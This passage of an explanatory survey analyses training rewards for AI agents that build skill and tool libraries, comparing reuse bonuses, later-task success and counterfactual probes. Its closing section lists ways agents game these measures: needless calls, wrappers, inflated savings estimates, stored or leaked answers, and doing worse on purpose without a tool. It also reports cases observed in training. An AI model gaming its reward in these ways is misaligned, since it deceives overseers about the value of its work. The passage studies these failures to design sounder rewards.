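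The longer chain did not improve the results. The agent solved 70.6% of tasks and 54.8% of scenarios, and it needed 2,585 tokens per task instead of 1,475. Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons. The agent wrote most of the relevant functions during the first task, so that task received most of the bonuses for making functions, while later tasks mostly received bonuses for using them. The attempts' libraries also diverged over the chain, which made comparisons within each GRPO group noisier in later tasks.

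Training on longer chains also takes more computation, because the agent must finish each task before starting the next. SAGE therefore gives no evidence that a reuse bonus can teach an agent to anticipate needs ten or twenty tasks ahead.

### What a useless call earns

To see what the bonus rewards, suppose that the agent solves each task with probability 0.7, independently of the other task and of the functions it calls. Calling a stored function during the second task is then useless, but it still earns

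- an expected bonus of 0.7 on the second task, because the agent solves that task 70% of the time;
- an expected bonus of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 on the first task, because the agent solves both tasks 49% of the time.

Together, these add 1.19 to the reward. If we ignore partial credit, the expected reward for solving the two tasks is 1.4, so a pointless call increases it by 85%.

The bonus can even reward the agent for using a function that makes it less likely to solve the task. If the agent solves the second task with probability p when it uses the function, its expected reward for that task is p + p = 2p, compared with 0.7 without the function. Using the function therefore gives a higher expected reward whenever p is above 0.35. For example, a function that lowered the success rate from 70% to 40% would raise the expected reward from 0.7 to 0.8.

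With a reward of 1 for each successful use of the invented tools, the bonus would total 7 for the invoice parser (B). It would total 42 for the date wrapper (A) if the agent solves 70% of the tasks in which it calls A.

SAGE's prompt prohibits tools like A. It requires every function to involve several processing steps, and a function that only returns the result of one API call doesn't qualify. However, the reward formula has no term for this rule, so breaking it doesn't directly lower the agent's reward. A function can also follow the rule and still save almost no work.

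SAGE's agent needed about four more steps per task when its library was empty, so at least some of its calls saved work, and the results don't suggest that it mainly collected bonuses for useless calls. But AppWorld makes useful reuse easy. Some tasks in the same scenario even have identical wording and differ only in the simulated user. With more varied tasks, the agent would have fewer chances to earn the bonus through useful calls, while useless calls would be just as easy to make.

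Useless calls may be common. *Skill or Skip?* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared paired runs with and without access to skills on several benchmarks. Access improved the outcome in about 14% of the pairs, made no clear difference in 78% and worsened it in 8%. If an agent used a skill in 100 such runs and succeeded in 70% of the 78 where it made no difference, a reuse bonus would reward about 69 successful runs. In about 55 of them, the agent would have done as well without the skill.

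### Why the bonus should depend on success

Removing the success condition can make training much worse, even though the condition doesn't exclude useless calls. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a model that judges which of two long answers is better and can check facts by searching Wikipedia, arXiv or PubMed. The researchers supplied these search tools, so the experiment is about rewarding tool use in general, not the use of a library the agent built.

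Their reward for a correct judgement is

reward = 1 + 0.5 × score for choosing suitable tools

The model receives no reward for a wrong judgement, however well it chose its tools. When Hu and colleagues awarded the tool score regardless of the judgement, the model searched excessively in both training and later tests. They attribute this to the reward it could get for suitable searches even when it misjudged the answers.

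When the tool score was removed, the model instead avoided searching, guessed from what it already knew, and became noticeably less accurate. So a reward for tool use can help when the model would otherwise neglect tools it needs. Doubling the weight of the tool score, with the success condition in place, made no significant difference to accuracy.

The effect of a success condition follows from the same arithmetic as for SAGE. Without the condition, a useless tool call always earns the full bonus. With it, the call earns the bonus only when the agent succeeds at the task. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time on a hard task and 95% on an easy one, the condition removes 90% of the average bonus for useless calls on the hard task but only 5% on the easy one.

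### ARISE and the penalty for working unaided

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ARISE*, apply a reuse bonus to mathematics. Their skills are short written methods of at most 220 characters. One example advises the model to rewrite both sides of an equation as powers of the same base. After solving a problem, the model summarises its successful attempts as a new skill. For later problems, it scores up to ten stored skills, and the system adds a skill to the prompt if the best score is high enough. The reward is

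- 0 for a wrong answer, with or without a skill;
- 1 for a correct answer without a skill;
- 2 for a correct answer with a skill.

ARISE's figures for skill use count the attempts that had a skill in the prompt, so they don't show whether the model followed it.

This reward can discourage correct answers. Suppose four of the eight attempts in a group are correct with a skill, three are correct without one, and one is wrong. The average reward is (4 × 2 + 3 × 1)/8 = 1.375. A correct answer without a skill gets a reward of 1, which is 0.375 below average, so training makes it less likely. This happens whenever correct answers with a skill outnumber wrong answers in the group. The pressure to use skills therefore grows as the model improves, even though the model may need them less.

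When the researchers removed the bonus and trained Qwen3-4B with a reward of 1 for any correct answer, skill use fell from 73% to 31%. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, and by 2.3 points on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 harder problems. The Omni-MATH drop is better evidence that the bonus helped, because it amounts to about 100 problems, compared with half a problem on AIME.

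But more skill use did not always mean better results. The researchers also varied the score that a skill needed before the system added it to the prompt:

| Required score | Skill use | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 89.3% | 55.2% |
| 0.35 (default) | 73.0% | 56.4% |
| 0.55 | 41.7% | 55.0% |

Accuracy was almost the same at 42% and 89% skill use. The differences in this table are small enough to be noise, and they don't support treating skill use as a goal in itself.

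ARISE also keeps a running average of the reward earned with each skill and uses it to decide which skills stay among the ten active ones. Li and colleagues warn that a skill that doesn't help can still have a high average if it is used on easy problems. To check for this, they measure whether the skill makes the model more confident in solutions already known to be correct. They use this check for monitoring, not as a reward, and run it in full only every 100 training steps. In between, they compare the results obtained with the skill to the overall average, so a skill used on easy problems can again look more useful than it is.

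### CIPO and the capped bonus

*CIPO* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) limits the reward an agent can get for using skills. Its training program finds sequences of two to six operations that often occur together in successful runs, such as listing a folder and reading a file, and turns each sequence into a skill. The agent then learns when to call a skill and when to carry out operations one at a time.

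CIPO's base reward has three parts. The first measures how much of a reference solution the agent covers. The second rewards the agent for finishing in fewer decisions, provided that it has made enough progress. The third gives the agent a bonus for calling a skill, but only if the skill's operations overlap with those in the reference solution. The agent loses reward for calling an irrelevant skill or calling the same skill repeatedly. The researchers capped the total skill bonus to keep the agent from calling skills only for the reward.

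Unlike SAGE's bonus, this one depends on whether a skill is relevant. It would give nothing for a date wrapper on a task whose reference solution never formats a date. But it requires a reference solution for every training task, and an agent that solves a task differently from the reference could lose reward for a good skill. Overlap also doesn't show that the skill was better than doing the same operations one by one. CIPO has a separate counterfactual reward for that comparison.

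A cap limits the reward an agent can gain from additional calls, but useless calls can still earn some reward. The cap can also be less effective than it looks when the program divides advantages by the standard deviation, as CIPO does. Suppose four attempts each earn a task reward of 1, and two also earn a skill bonus of 0.1. The average is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. They would be the same if two attempts had succeeded with a reward of 1 and two had failed with a reward of 0. When attempts are otherwise equal, even a tiny bonus therefore has as much influence as the difference between success and failure.

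This should happen less often in CIPO than with a pass-or-fail reward, because attempts can cover different amounts of the reference solution. The published ablations vary other parts of the method, so they don't show how well the cap works.

### Training without a reuse bonus

Some researchers don't reward skill use. *Two Birds with One Stone* (2026) trains a model to search for skills and apply them, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It doesn't reward the model for finding the "right" skill because labels for that skill are hard to obtain at scale, and because rewarding only that skill might discourage the model from exploring others that would also solve the task.

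This removes the direct incentive for useless calls, but the model must still learn from the final result whether a skill helped. Chen and colleagues point out that later steps can correct the damage from a bad call, so the run still succeeds. They instead trained models on pairs of continuations from the same point in a run, one with the skill and one without. The models learned to prefer the successful continuation, or the shorter one if both succeeded. The training also included ordinary comparisons between successful and failed runs.

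The training reduced skill use in one case and increased it in another. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, Qwen3-8B's skill calls fell from 2.55 per task to 0.44, and its success rate rose by 10.9 points. On BFCL, a test of calling software functions, Qwen3-14B's skill calls rose from 0.73 per task to 1.01, and its success rate rose from 18.5% to 24.2%. A reuse bonus would have encouraged more calls in both cases.

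## Training rewards that pay for better results on later tasks

A reuse bonus rewards an agent for using a tool whether or not the tool helps. Researchers can instead base the reward on success in later tasks, which the library is supposed to improve. The model that changes the library then earns more when later tasks go better, regardless of how often agents use the stored skills. The systems below store written skills rather than code, but the same rewards would apply to tools.

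### A curator trained on another model's success

*SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models, an executor and a curator. The executor solves the tasks using stored skills. Training changes only the curator, which reads each finished run and then adds, revises or deletes skills.

Each training example is a group of related tasks, such as household tasks of the same type. The library starts empty, and the curator updates it after every task in the group. The reward for the whole sequence of updates is

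reward = T + 1.0 × V + 0.1 × Q + 0.05 × B

- T is the executor's success rate from the second task on. The first task doesn't count, because the library is still empty.
- V is the share of the curator's commands that are valid and run without error.
- Q is a score that another model, Qwen3-32B, gives the content of the skills.
- B measures brevity. It is 1 minus the length of the library divided by the length of the text that the curator reads, averaged over the tasks. This discourages the curator from copying whole runs into the library.

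Suppose a group has five tasks and the executor solves three of the last four. All commands are valid, Q is 0.8, and the library is on average a fifth as long as the curator's input. The reward is then 0.75 + 1.0 + 0.08 + 0.04 = 1.87.

Valid commands contribute the most to this total, but they soon stop affecting training. Once every attempt in a GRPO group contains only valid commands, V is the same for all of them and cancels out. One more solved task would add 0.25, which is more than Q and B can contribute combined if Q runs from 0 to 1.

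During training, the same language model acts as the executor and judges whether the executor succeeded. The curator could therefore earn some reward for a skill that makes wrong work look finished.

Ouyang and colleagues tested the curator on 140 tasks from ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks:

| Curator | Solved by Qwen3-8B as executor | Solved by Gemini 2.5 Pro as executor |
|---|---|---|
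| None (no library) | 47.9% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.1% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, untrained | 50.7% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 61.2% | 80.2% |

Training improved the small curator by 8.1 to 9.5 points. Gemini did nearly as well as the trained curator when it wrote skills for itself, but far worse when it wrote them for the small executor. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that Gemini's skills didn't suit a weaker model, which is consistent with GPT-5 mini not benefiting from expert skills.

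A downside of training with one executor is that the curator may work less well with others. *EASE* trained three such curators, each with a different executor, and each worked best with its own. With another executor, a curator did 2.3 to 10 points worse than the curator trained with that executor.

In the ablations, the success rate fell from 61.2% to 60.0% without the brevity term and to 58.6% without the quality score. It fell most, to 57.3%, when the researchers trained on random sequences of tasks instead of related groups. That makes sense, because results on unrelated later tasks can't measure a skill's value. But the full system's result had a standard deviation of 4.6 points over three runs, so none of these drops is strong evidence by itself.

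The reward also changed what the curator did. Early in training it mostly added skills, often with general tips. Later it revised existing skills more often, and its additions covered what to do when a step fails or when to depart from the usual procedure. It deleted few skills throughout. With the trained curator, the executor used a larger share of the library but fewer skills per task.

### What success on later tasks leaves out

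This reward does not depend on how often the executor uses a skill. In the invented example, the date wrapper (A) would add nothing to T, although a reuse bonus like SAGE's would reward most of its 60 calls. The invoice parser (B) would add 0.04 to T because the agent solves four more of the 100 tasks with it.

T also stays the same when a tool only reduces the work on tasks the agent would solve anyway, even if it halves that work. A useless skill lowers the reward only slightly, through the brevity term.

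### One model that solves and curates

In *SkillRise*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a single model both to solve tasks and to maintain a document of skills. The model works through three related tasks, roughly from easy to hard, and rewrites the document after the first and second. Only this document carries over to the next task.

For solving a task, the model gets that task's result. For writing the document, it gets the results of the tasks that follow, with later ones discounted. If r₂ and r₃ are the results of the second and third tasks, then

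reward for the document written after task 1 = 0.6 × r₂ + 0.36 × r₃

reward for the document written after task 2 = 0.6 × r₃

Training compares documents only with other documents written at the same point in the sequence. Otherwise, a poor document could get credit because the model had just solved the task before it.

Lu and colleagues tested the document's contribution by training another version on the same sequences without it. On ALFWorld, the full system finished training about 3 points ahead of that version and more than 6 points ahead of plain GRPO. So about half or somewhat more of its lead over GRPO came from something other than the document, perhaps practising related tasks together.

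Changing the discount factor from 0.6 to other values between 0.3 and 0.7 changed the result by only about one point. With just three tasks, there is little later reward to discount, so this result doesn't show how to weight benefits that arrive 20 tasks later. In a separate test on 128 tasks, the model solved 83.6% when it could carry its document through two tasks and 87.5%, or five more tasks, when it could carry it through six.

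### Luck in the later tasks

All attempts in a GRPO group face the same tasks, so differences in difficulty cancel out. Luck within each run does not.

Suppose a group has ten tasks, nine of which count towards T. The executor solves each task 50% of the time with one library and 55% of the time with a better one. The standard deviation of T is about √(0.25/9) = 0.17, more than three times the true difference of 0.05. If we compare one run with each library, the better library gets the higher T only about 58% of the time, counting ties as half. Luck averages out over many groups, so training needs many runs to learn from a small improvement.

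SkillOS also gives every update in a sequence the same credit. If the curator adds a useful skill after the second task and a harmful one after the sixth, training reinforces both or discourages both.

*EASE* uses nearly the same reward but trains only on skill changes that could have influenced later work. For a change to count, the system must retrieve the skill on a later task, or the change must have kept the skill from being retrieved. The executor's actions on such a task must also differ from its actions without skills by more than they normally vary between runs.

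Dropping both conditions lowered the success rate on ALFWorld by 4.8 to 6.5 points, depending on the executor. Training on a random selection of changes of the same size did no better than training on all of them, so the benefit came from which changes the conditions selected. But the conditions only identify changes that may have affected the executor's behaviour. The reward for the whole sequence still determines whether training encourages or discourages those changes.

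*EASE* also tested individual changes by undoing each one and rerunning the affected tasks. On average, a change had raised the success rate by 2.67 points, compared with 1.67 for changes by curators trained with SkillOS. Chance variation across nine tasks can easily hide effects this small.

### Running the same tasks with and without the change

A counterfactual reward is the difference in results between matched runs with and without a tool or a library change. It applies the idea of an ablation during training. *SKILLMASTER* (Yang, Piao and colleagues, 2026) uses such a reward to train an agent that manages its own library.

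After each training task, the agent reviews its run and decides whether to add a skill to its library, revise one or leave the library alone. If the agent proposes a change, the system selects four probe tasks, which it runs only to test the change. In ALFWorld, these are other training tasks of the same type, such as heating food. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, they involve the same category of product. The agent attempts each probe once with the old library and once with the changed one.

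A failed probe scores 0. A successful one scores

1 + (M − steps)/M

where M is the maximum number of steps. The reward for the change is its utility, plus a small reward for using the correct format:

utility = average change in score + 0.3 × (probes that improved − probes that got worse)/4

Suppose M is 50 and the agent fails one of four probes with the old library. With the changed library, it solves that probe in 20 steps, so the score on that probe rises from 0 to 1 + 30/50 = 1.6. The other three scores stay the same, so the average change is 1.6/4 = 0.4. The second term adds 0.3 × 1/4 = 0.075, for a utility of 0.475.

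A change can also have positive utility by saving steps. One ALFWorld skill included a step to put food in the microwave before heating it, but heating worked only while the agent held the food. After the agent corrected the skill, the heating part of one probe took two steps instead of eight. With M = 50, saving six steps raises a probe's score by 0.12. If nothing else changed, the utility would be 0.12/4 + 0.075 = 0.105.

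Saving one step would still give 0.08, because the smallest improvement counts as much in the second term as completing a task that would otherwise have failed. Yang and colleagues added this term to reduce the influence of a single unusual probe, but it also gives tiny differences more weight.

During training, the system keeps a change only if its utility is positive. There are no probes during testing, and every valid change goes into the library.

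### How often a useless change passes

Four probes are a small sample. Suppose the change to the library has no effect, so the agent solves each probe half the time with either library, and suppose for simplicity that only success counts. Each probe then has a 1/4 chance of improving, a 1/4 chance of getting worse and a 1/2 chance of staying the same. The change passes if more probes improve than get worse.

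The number of improvements equals the number of setbacks with probability 70/256, or about 27%. Improvements outnumber setbacks in half of the remaining 73% of cases, so a useless change passes about 36% of the time.

Counting steps makes a useless change more likely to pass. Two successful runs rarely take exactly the same number of steps, so there are far fewer ties, and the chance that such a change passes can approach 50%.

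A useful change passes the test only somewhat more often. When only success counts, a change that raises the success rate from 50% to 60% passes about 48% of the time, even though a gain that size would be large for a single skill.

This noise matters less for training the agent than for building the library. Useless changes have an average utility of zero, so over thousands of changes the agent gets no net reward for the useless ones. But the system decides only once whether to keep each change, and a useless skill that passes by luck stays in the library until the agent revises it, because SkillMaster's agent has no command for deleting skills.

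In *SkillScaffold*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of noise by estimating each skill's effect twice, from separate runs. The two estimates had opposite signs 23% of the time with one run per condition, and still 16% of the time with eight.

### What the probes added to SkillMaster

SkillMaster's agent first learned by imitating examples from Claude and started with a library adapted from an earlier system. Yang and colleagues ran controls to separate these advantages from the training with probes:

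| Training | ALFWorld tasks solved | WebShop tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GRPO with a review after each task, but no library changes | 78.4% | 66.9% |
| Imitation, then GRPO with a fixed library | 92.2% | 75.8% |
| SkillMaster | 98.7% | 82.0% |

On ALFWorld, imitation and the fixed library account for 14.6 of the 21.1 points by which SkillMaster beat plain GRPO. The other 6.5 points come from training the agent to manage its library, which added 6.2 points on WebShop. Yang and colleagues report worse results when they removed the utility reward or chose probes at random, which suggests that the probes contributed to the gains from this training. Results fell most when they removed the imitation stage.

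The agent's improvement did not come from the skills it collected during training. When the researchers restored the original skill library before testing, success hardly changed on ALFWorld (98.4%) and rose to 84.7% on WebShop. The agent could still add skills during these tests, so they did not measure how it would do with the original library alone.

Another test better measures the value of the agent's own skills. Starting with an empty library on WebShop, the agent solved 65.6% of tasks when it couldn't add skills and 71.9% when it could, compared with 85.2% when it started with the original library. So the agent's new skills were useful, but they didn't make up for the missing original library.

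As training went on, the share of reviews that led the agent to change its library fell from 18.8% to 2.3%. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a shift from exploring to consolidating. The reward could also explain it, because an agent that already solves almost every task has little to gain from a change and can still lose reward if the change does harm.

The probes increased training time per step by about 32% on ALFWorld. Each proposed change requires eight additional runs, so longer tasks or more frequent changes would add more time.

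### What to compare and which model to reward

Other systems use similar differences to reward other kinds of behaviour. D2Skill, from *Dynamic Dual-Granularity Skill Bank for Agentic RL* (Tu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), rewards the use of skills. SAPO, from *Co-Evolving Skill Generation and Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), rewards writing them. Shen, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a separate editor called Skill-α. CIPO adds a counterfactual term for the decision to call a skill, alongside its capped reuse bonus.

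| System | What it compares | Task | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillMaster | Runs with the old and the changed library | Four others of the same kind | The agent's change to the library |
| D2Skill | Runs with and without stored skills | The current one | The agent's use of skills |
| SAPO | Runs with and without one new skill | The one that prompted the skill | The agent's writing of the skill |
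| Skill-α | Runs with the old and the edited skill | One related to the evidence | The editor's change to the skill |
| SkillScaffold | How likely recorded actions are with and without a skill | The current one | The agent's writing of the skill |
| CIPO | A skill call and the same operations one at a time | The current one | The agent's choice to call the skill |

In D2Skill, the agent makes four attempts at each training task with skills and four without. Each attempt with skills gets the bonus

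λ × (result − success rate without skills)

where the result is 1 or 0 and λ sets the size of the bonus. If the agent solves the task in three of four attempts without skills, a success with skills earns 0.25λ and a failure costs 0.75λ. A skill that makes no difference therefore earns nothing on average, unlike a useless call under SAGE's reuse bonus.

This bonus teaches the agent to use skills better, not to write them. In most of Tu and colleagues' experiments, a stronger outside model writes the skills. The system also uses the difference to decide which skills to retrieve and delete, but all the general skills retrieved for a task get the same credit, so a useless skill can gain credit from being retrieved with a good one.

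Removing the attempts made without skills lowered the best success rate on 128 ALFWorld tasks from 72.7% to 68.8%, a difference of five tasks. Never deleting skills lowered it to 57.8%, so keeping the library small seems to have mattered more than the bonus.

SAPO avoids shared credit by testing one new skill at a time. The agent makes half of its attempts with the skills already retrieved, writes a new skill based on those attempts, and makes the other half with the new skill added. The difference in results between the two halves measures what the new skill adds to the others, so a copy of a retrieved skill should earn no reward. Both halves also serve as ordinary training runs, so the comparison takes no extra attempts.

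Before training the agent this way, Zhang and colleagues used the same comparison to test skills written by GPT-5.4. Some skills helped and others did harm, and the average effect stayed close to zero throughout training. This is a poor result because they tested the skills on the same tasks whose failures GPT-5.4 had just analysed.

SAPO's main weakness is that the reward for writing a skill depends on the task that prompted it, so a skill that stores the answer could get as high a reward as a general procedure. Before storing a skill, the system averages its effect over four similar tasks, but the agent wrote the skill from attempts at all four. The system then keeps only the top 20% of skills, provided that their effect is positive and they aren't too similar to stored ones.

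Without the reward for writing skills, the success rate fell from 92.2% to 90.2% on ALFWorld and from 78.1% to 73.4% on WebShop. Storing new skills without first checking their effect lowered the rate to 90.6% on ALFWorld and 75.0% on WebShop.

Skill-α makes the simplest comparison. A fixed worker model, GPT-4o, attempts one task with the old skill and with each edited version. An edit gets a reward of 1 if it improves the score and 0 otherwise. The editor can also leave the skill unchanged, which gets a reward of 1 if no edit in the group improves the score.

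Suppose the other seven edits in a group of eight are useless and the worker solves the task half the time. A useless edit then earns 1 with probability 0.25, while leaving the skill alone earns 1 about half the time. So the reward discourages pointless edits, even though it uses a single task. But an edit that ruins the worker's result gets 0, the same as one that leaves the result unchanged, so the editor has no additional reason to avoid serious harm.

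With GPT-4o as the worker, Skill-α's skills led to success rates 3.1 points higher than the best competing method's on one benchmark and 6.7 points higher on another. These results are for the whole system, so they don't isolate the reward's effect.

SkillScaffold scores a skill without running the task again. The agent first attempts the task four times without skills, then writes several candidate skills. For each candidate, the system calculates how likely the agent would have been to take its recorded actions if that skill had been in the prompt. A skill scores well if it makes the actions from successful attempts more likely and those from failed attempts less likely.

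A separate check showed that these scores contain useful information. The agent solved 61.8% of tasks without a skill, 60.1% with a randomly chosen candidate, 63.0% when it always used the highest-scoring candidate, and 67.6% when it used that candidate only if its score was positive. Using no skill when the highest score wasn't positive added 4.6 percentage points, more than the 2.9 points gained by choosing the highest-scoring candidate over a random one.

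But this method scores a skill only against attempts the agent has already made. A skill that describes a new and better approach might make the recorded successes less likely and so get a low score. When all four attempts fail, any text that makes the recorded actions less likely scores well, even if it leads to a different mistake.

Zhong and colleagues report that on tasks chosen because four attempts had failed, success rose by 21.1 points once the agent had a skill. Part of that rise is probably chance, since results on tasks chosen this way tend to improve on the next try even without a skill. The trained agent also works without any skills, so SkillScaffold uses them to train the model, not to build a lasting library.

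SKILLC, another method, measures the difference between how well an agent does with a skill and without it. It uses this difference only to assign credit, never as a bonus. An agent that gets the difference as a bonus can increase it by doing worse without the skill, as well as by doing better with it.

### Rewarding a delayed benefit at once

The benefit of a new skill normally appears over many later tasks. SkillMaster's probes estimate that benefit immediately, so the agent gets its reward before it starts the next task. In SkillRise, by contrast, the model's reward for writing a document comes from its own success on the tasks that follow. With SkillMaster's approach, an agent could therefore learn to make tools that help later without being trained on the results of its own later tasks. This is an inference from how the two systems work. Yang and colleagues present the probes as a way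 to measure a skill's quality.

Probes also avoid some of the problems that SAGE had with longer chains of tasks. A system can run the probes in parallel, and all of them test the same change. A benefit that would normally appear 50 tasks later takes no longer to measure than one that would appear in the next task.

It is hard to choose probes that represent the later tasks. SkillMaster relies on known task types and product categories, which an agent doing varied work would not have. Four probes chosen at random from the 100 tasks in the invented example would have only about a 28% chance of including one that involved an invoice, so the parser would usually seem useless.

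Choosing only invoice tasks solves that problem but leaves out how rarely invoices come up. The parser raises the success rate on invoice tasks from three in eight to seven in eight. If only success counts, its expected utility is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. That value would be the same whether invoices made up 8% of later tasks or 0.8%, even though at 0.8% the parser's description would use more tokens than its calls save.

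SkillMaster's reward doesn't account for how often such tasks occur or for the resources needed to make and store a skill. To reward a tool's value as defined at the outset, a designer would have to multiply the gain on the probes by the expected number of similar tasks and then subtract those resources.

Even without these corrections, the probes would rank the invented tools more accurately than a reuse count does. The date wrapper is called 60 times, but its expected utility is zero because it changes no outcomes and saves tokens rather than steps. The single-task code also gets zero, although making it took 10,000 tokens.

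## How each measure can be gamed, and which defences hold

An agent games a measure when it raises the score without raising the value the score stands for. It can do this unintentionally, because training reinforces whatever raises the reward and a pointless wrapper is easier to write than a good invoice parser.

Few published cases of gaming involve libraries that agents built for themselves. Most of the evidence comes from agents using tools that researchers supplied, from written instructions that a program revised to get higher scores, and from people who could earn money when others used their code. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems surprising their developers, some by exploiting a flawed training signal. Since such exploits are common elsewhere, the shortage of library cases may only mean that few researchers have looked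 for them.

| Measure | Cheapest way to raise it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse count | Needless calls | Observed in training, with supplied tools |
| Reuse count | Wrappers, or one tool split into several | Reasoned for agents; people have done something similar |
| Estimated savings | Overstating the work avoided | Reasoned |
| Held-out gain | Stored answers | Models retrieved stored answers in training, but not through a library |
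| Held-out gain | Influence over which tasks test the tool | Reasoned |
| Ablation | Doing worse without the tool, or making other tools depend on it | Reasoned |
| Task stream | Doing badly or leaving work undone early on | Reasoned |
| Judged quality | Text that pleases the judge | Observed in optimised instructions, mostly when researchers asked for exploits |

### Reuse counts

The easiest way to raise a reuse count is to call a tool that the task doesn't need. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, saw this in training. Their agent answered questions about where objects are in a photograph and could zoom in on parts of it. When only correct answers were rewarded, the share of attempts that used the zoom fell from about 20% to 2%. A bonus for correct answers that used the zoom raised the share to 100%, but accuracy was barely higher (59.9%, compared with 59.2% without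 the bonus). Midway through training, the agent with the bonus zoomed in about three times as often, but its choice of areas was no more varied. It also did worse on a separate test of depth perception (74.5% against 76.7%).

The zoom helped somewhat, since an agent that could never use it reached only 58.1%. But the bonus kept rewarding more use long after more use had stopped helping.

*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) describes a more extreme case with chemistry tools. One version of the reward measured how many of the necessary calls the agent made and did not penalise extra ones. The agent averaged 18.33 calls per question, while the questions needed an average of 3.15. Half of the calls repeated a tool it had already used, and in 97% of attempts it ran out of calls before giving an answer. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) uses the term "tool-call hacking" for exploits of this kind in research agents.

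An agent could also split one tool into several. In the invented example, it could replace the invoice parser (B) with four functions, for the layout, amounts, dates and names. If it called all four on each of the eight invoices, the count would rise from 8 to 32. The agent would gain nothing from splitting under SAGE, whose bonus doesn't grow with the number of functions used. There appears to be no published case of an agent learning to split tools or write wrappers because of a reuse bonus.

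### What programmers did for money

People have done much the same on a large scale. The tea protocol pays open-source developers in cryptocurrency. It ranks each package by how many others depend on it, and pays more for a higher rank (*what happened to tea*, 2026). Registering a thousand packages therefore paid better than registering one, and developers could raise the packages' ranks by making them depend on each other, which took one line of text per dependency.

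As a result, people flooded npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, with packages. DevClass' *Npm overflowing with Tea spam* reports more than 890,000 new packages in six months, around 70% of them tea spam. heise's *Open Source* calls this a "cobra effect", meaning a reward that worsens the problem it is meant to solve. The flood continued into late 2025. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* reports that many of the packages it found then had little code or copied code and depended on each other in circles.

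These publishers set out to exploit the scheme, whereas an agent in training has to find an exploit by chance. But an agent can write another function as easily as the publishers could register a package. Paying employees to contribute or reuse components is an older idea, but there seems to be little public evidence on how programmers responded.

Trivial code can also become popular when it is free to use. Wilson (2021), in *Why Do Developers Use Trivial Packages?*, reviews a study of npm by Abdalkareem and colleagues, who defined a trivial package as one with at most 35 lines and a complexity of at most 10. Such packages made up 16.8% of the total. In a survey, 88 developers who used them said the packages were well written, well tested and saved them time. Their main worry was the extra dependencies.

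They were partly wrong about the testing, since only 45.2% of the trivial packages had any tests. Wilson explains that the packages are reliable anyway because so many people use them that faults are soon found. So a tool's small size is not evidence of gaming. But a private library has only one agent as its user, so heavy use there is much weaker evidence that a tool works.

### Estimated savings

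A savings score depends on an estimate of how much work the task would have taken without the tool. If the agent supplies this estimate, it can raise the score by inflating the estimate. For example, if the agent claimed that the invoice parser saves 10,000 tokens per call instead of 3,000, the parser's total over 100 tasks would rise from −1,000 to +55,000.

If the score is based on program length, the agent can raise it by padding the tool with useless code, because each call then appears to replace more code. Under the compression formula, adding 100 useless tokens to a parser that is used eight times would add 700 tokens of apparent savings. If the score counts steps, as SkillMaster's does, the agent can combine several commands into one function and do the same work in fewer steps.

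Such figures can be inflated without cheating. QSM's *Familiar Metric Management* describes a check-clearing system with 635,363 lines of code. Its developers wrote 56,592 of them and reused the rest. Crediting them with every line makes their output look 11 times as large. But without reuse, they would probably have written far fewer than 578,771 lines to replace the reused code, as with the general invoice parser.

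### Held-out gains

An agent can raise a held-out score by storing an answer it obtained before the test. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes training runs in which models found reference solutions to coding tasks in the project's history, in copies of the source code and in package caches. In one early run, this happened in 12.33% of all attempts at one group of tasks, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. The researchers then removed the leaks and protected the test files.

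These models weren't building a library, but an agent that was could have saved a function that searches caches for solutions. If the held-out tasks had the same leak, testing the function on them would show a large transfer gain instead of exposing the problem.

Revising a skill on training tasks can also overfit it to those tasks, even if no answers leak. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, examined 21 skills that had improved results on their training tasks. On new tasks of the same kind, five kept the whole gain, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. One revision turned "create a summary file when one is required" into a rule to always create one, after which the training score rose by 5 points and the test score fell by 5. A reward based on the training tasks would reinforce this ordinary overfitting.

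Some stored details are hard to classify. Lin and colleagues describe a skill for a control simulation that contains general equations and the exact file format that the test requires. The skill raised another agent's success rate from 20% to 60%, but we can't tell from that figure how much each part contributed.

An agent may also influence which tasks test its tools. *CODESKILL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write skills for a coding agent. To test a new skill, the system searches the training tasks using the skill's text and picks one of the closest matches. This avoids testing the skill on unrelated tasks, but the model could learn to describe each skill so narrowly that the system tests it only where it helps most, even if such tasks are rare. If the search can return the task that the skill came from, a skill that just stores the answer would also score well. The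 final evaluation prevents this by hiding any skill derived from the task being tested.

### Ablations

An ablation score rises if the agent does better with the tool or worse without it. Suppose the same model does both runs, and the reward for each pair is the sum of the two results plus λ times the difference between them. If the agent lowers its success rate without the tool by 10 percentage points, it gains 0.1λ from the difference but loses 0.1 from the sum. Doing worse on purpose therefore raises the reward only if λ is greater than 1, or if the result without the tool is left out of the sum.

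CIPO avoids this incentive by adding part of the difference to the better run's reward and subtracting the same amount from the other's, so the pair's total reward stays the same before clipping and normalisation. *SKILLC* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) never turns the difference into a bonus.

An agent can raise a tool's measured value by making other tools depend on it, which is easier than doing worse on purpose. If the agent rewrites the invoice parser (B) so that it calls the date wrapper (A), leave-one-out and Shapley values both credit A with successes that come from B, as in the earlier example of dependent tools. A tester can correct for this by replacing each call to A with the command that A runs, and then hiding A.

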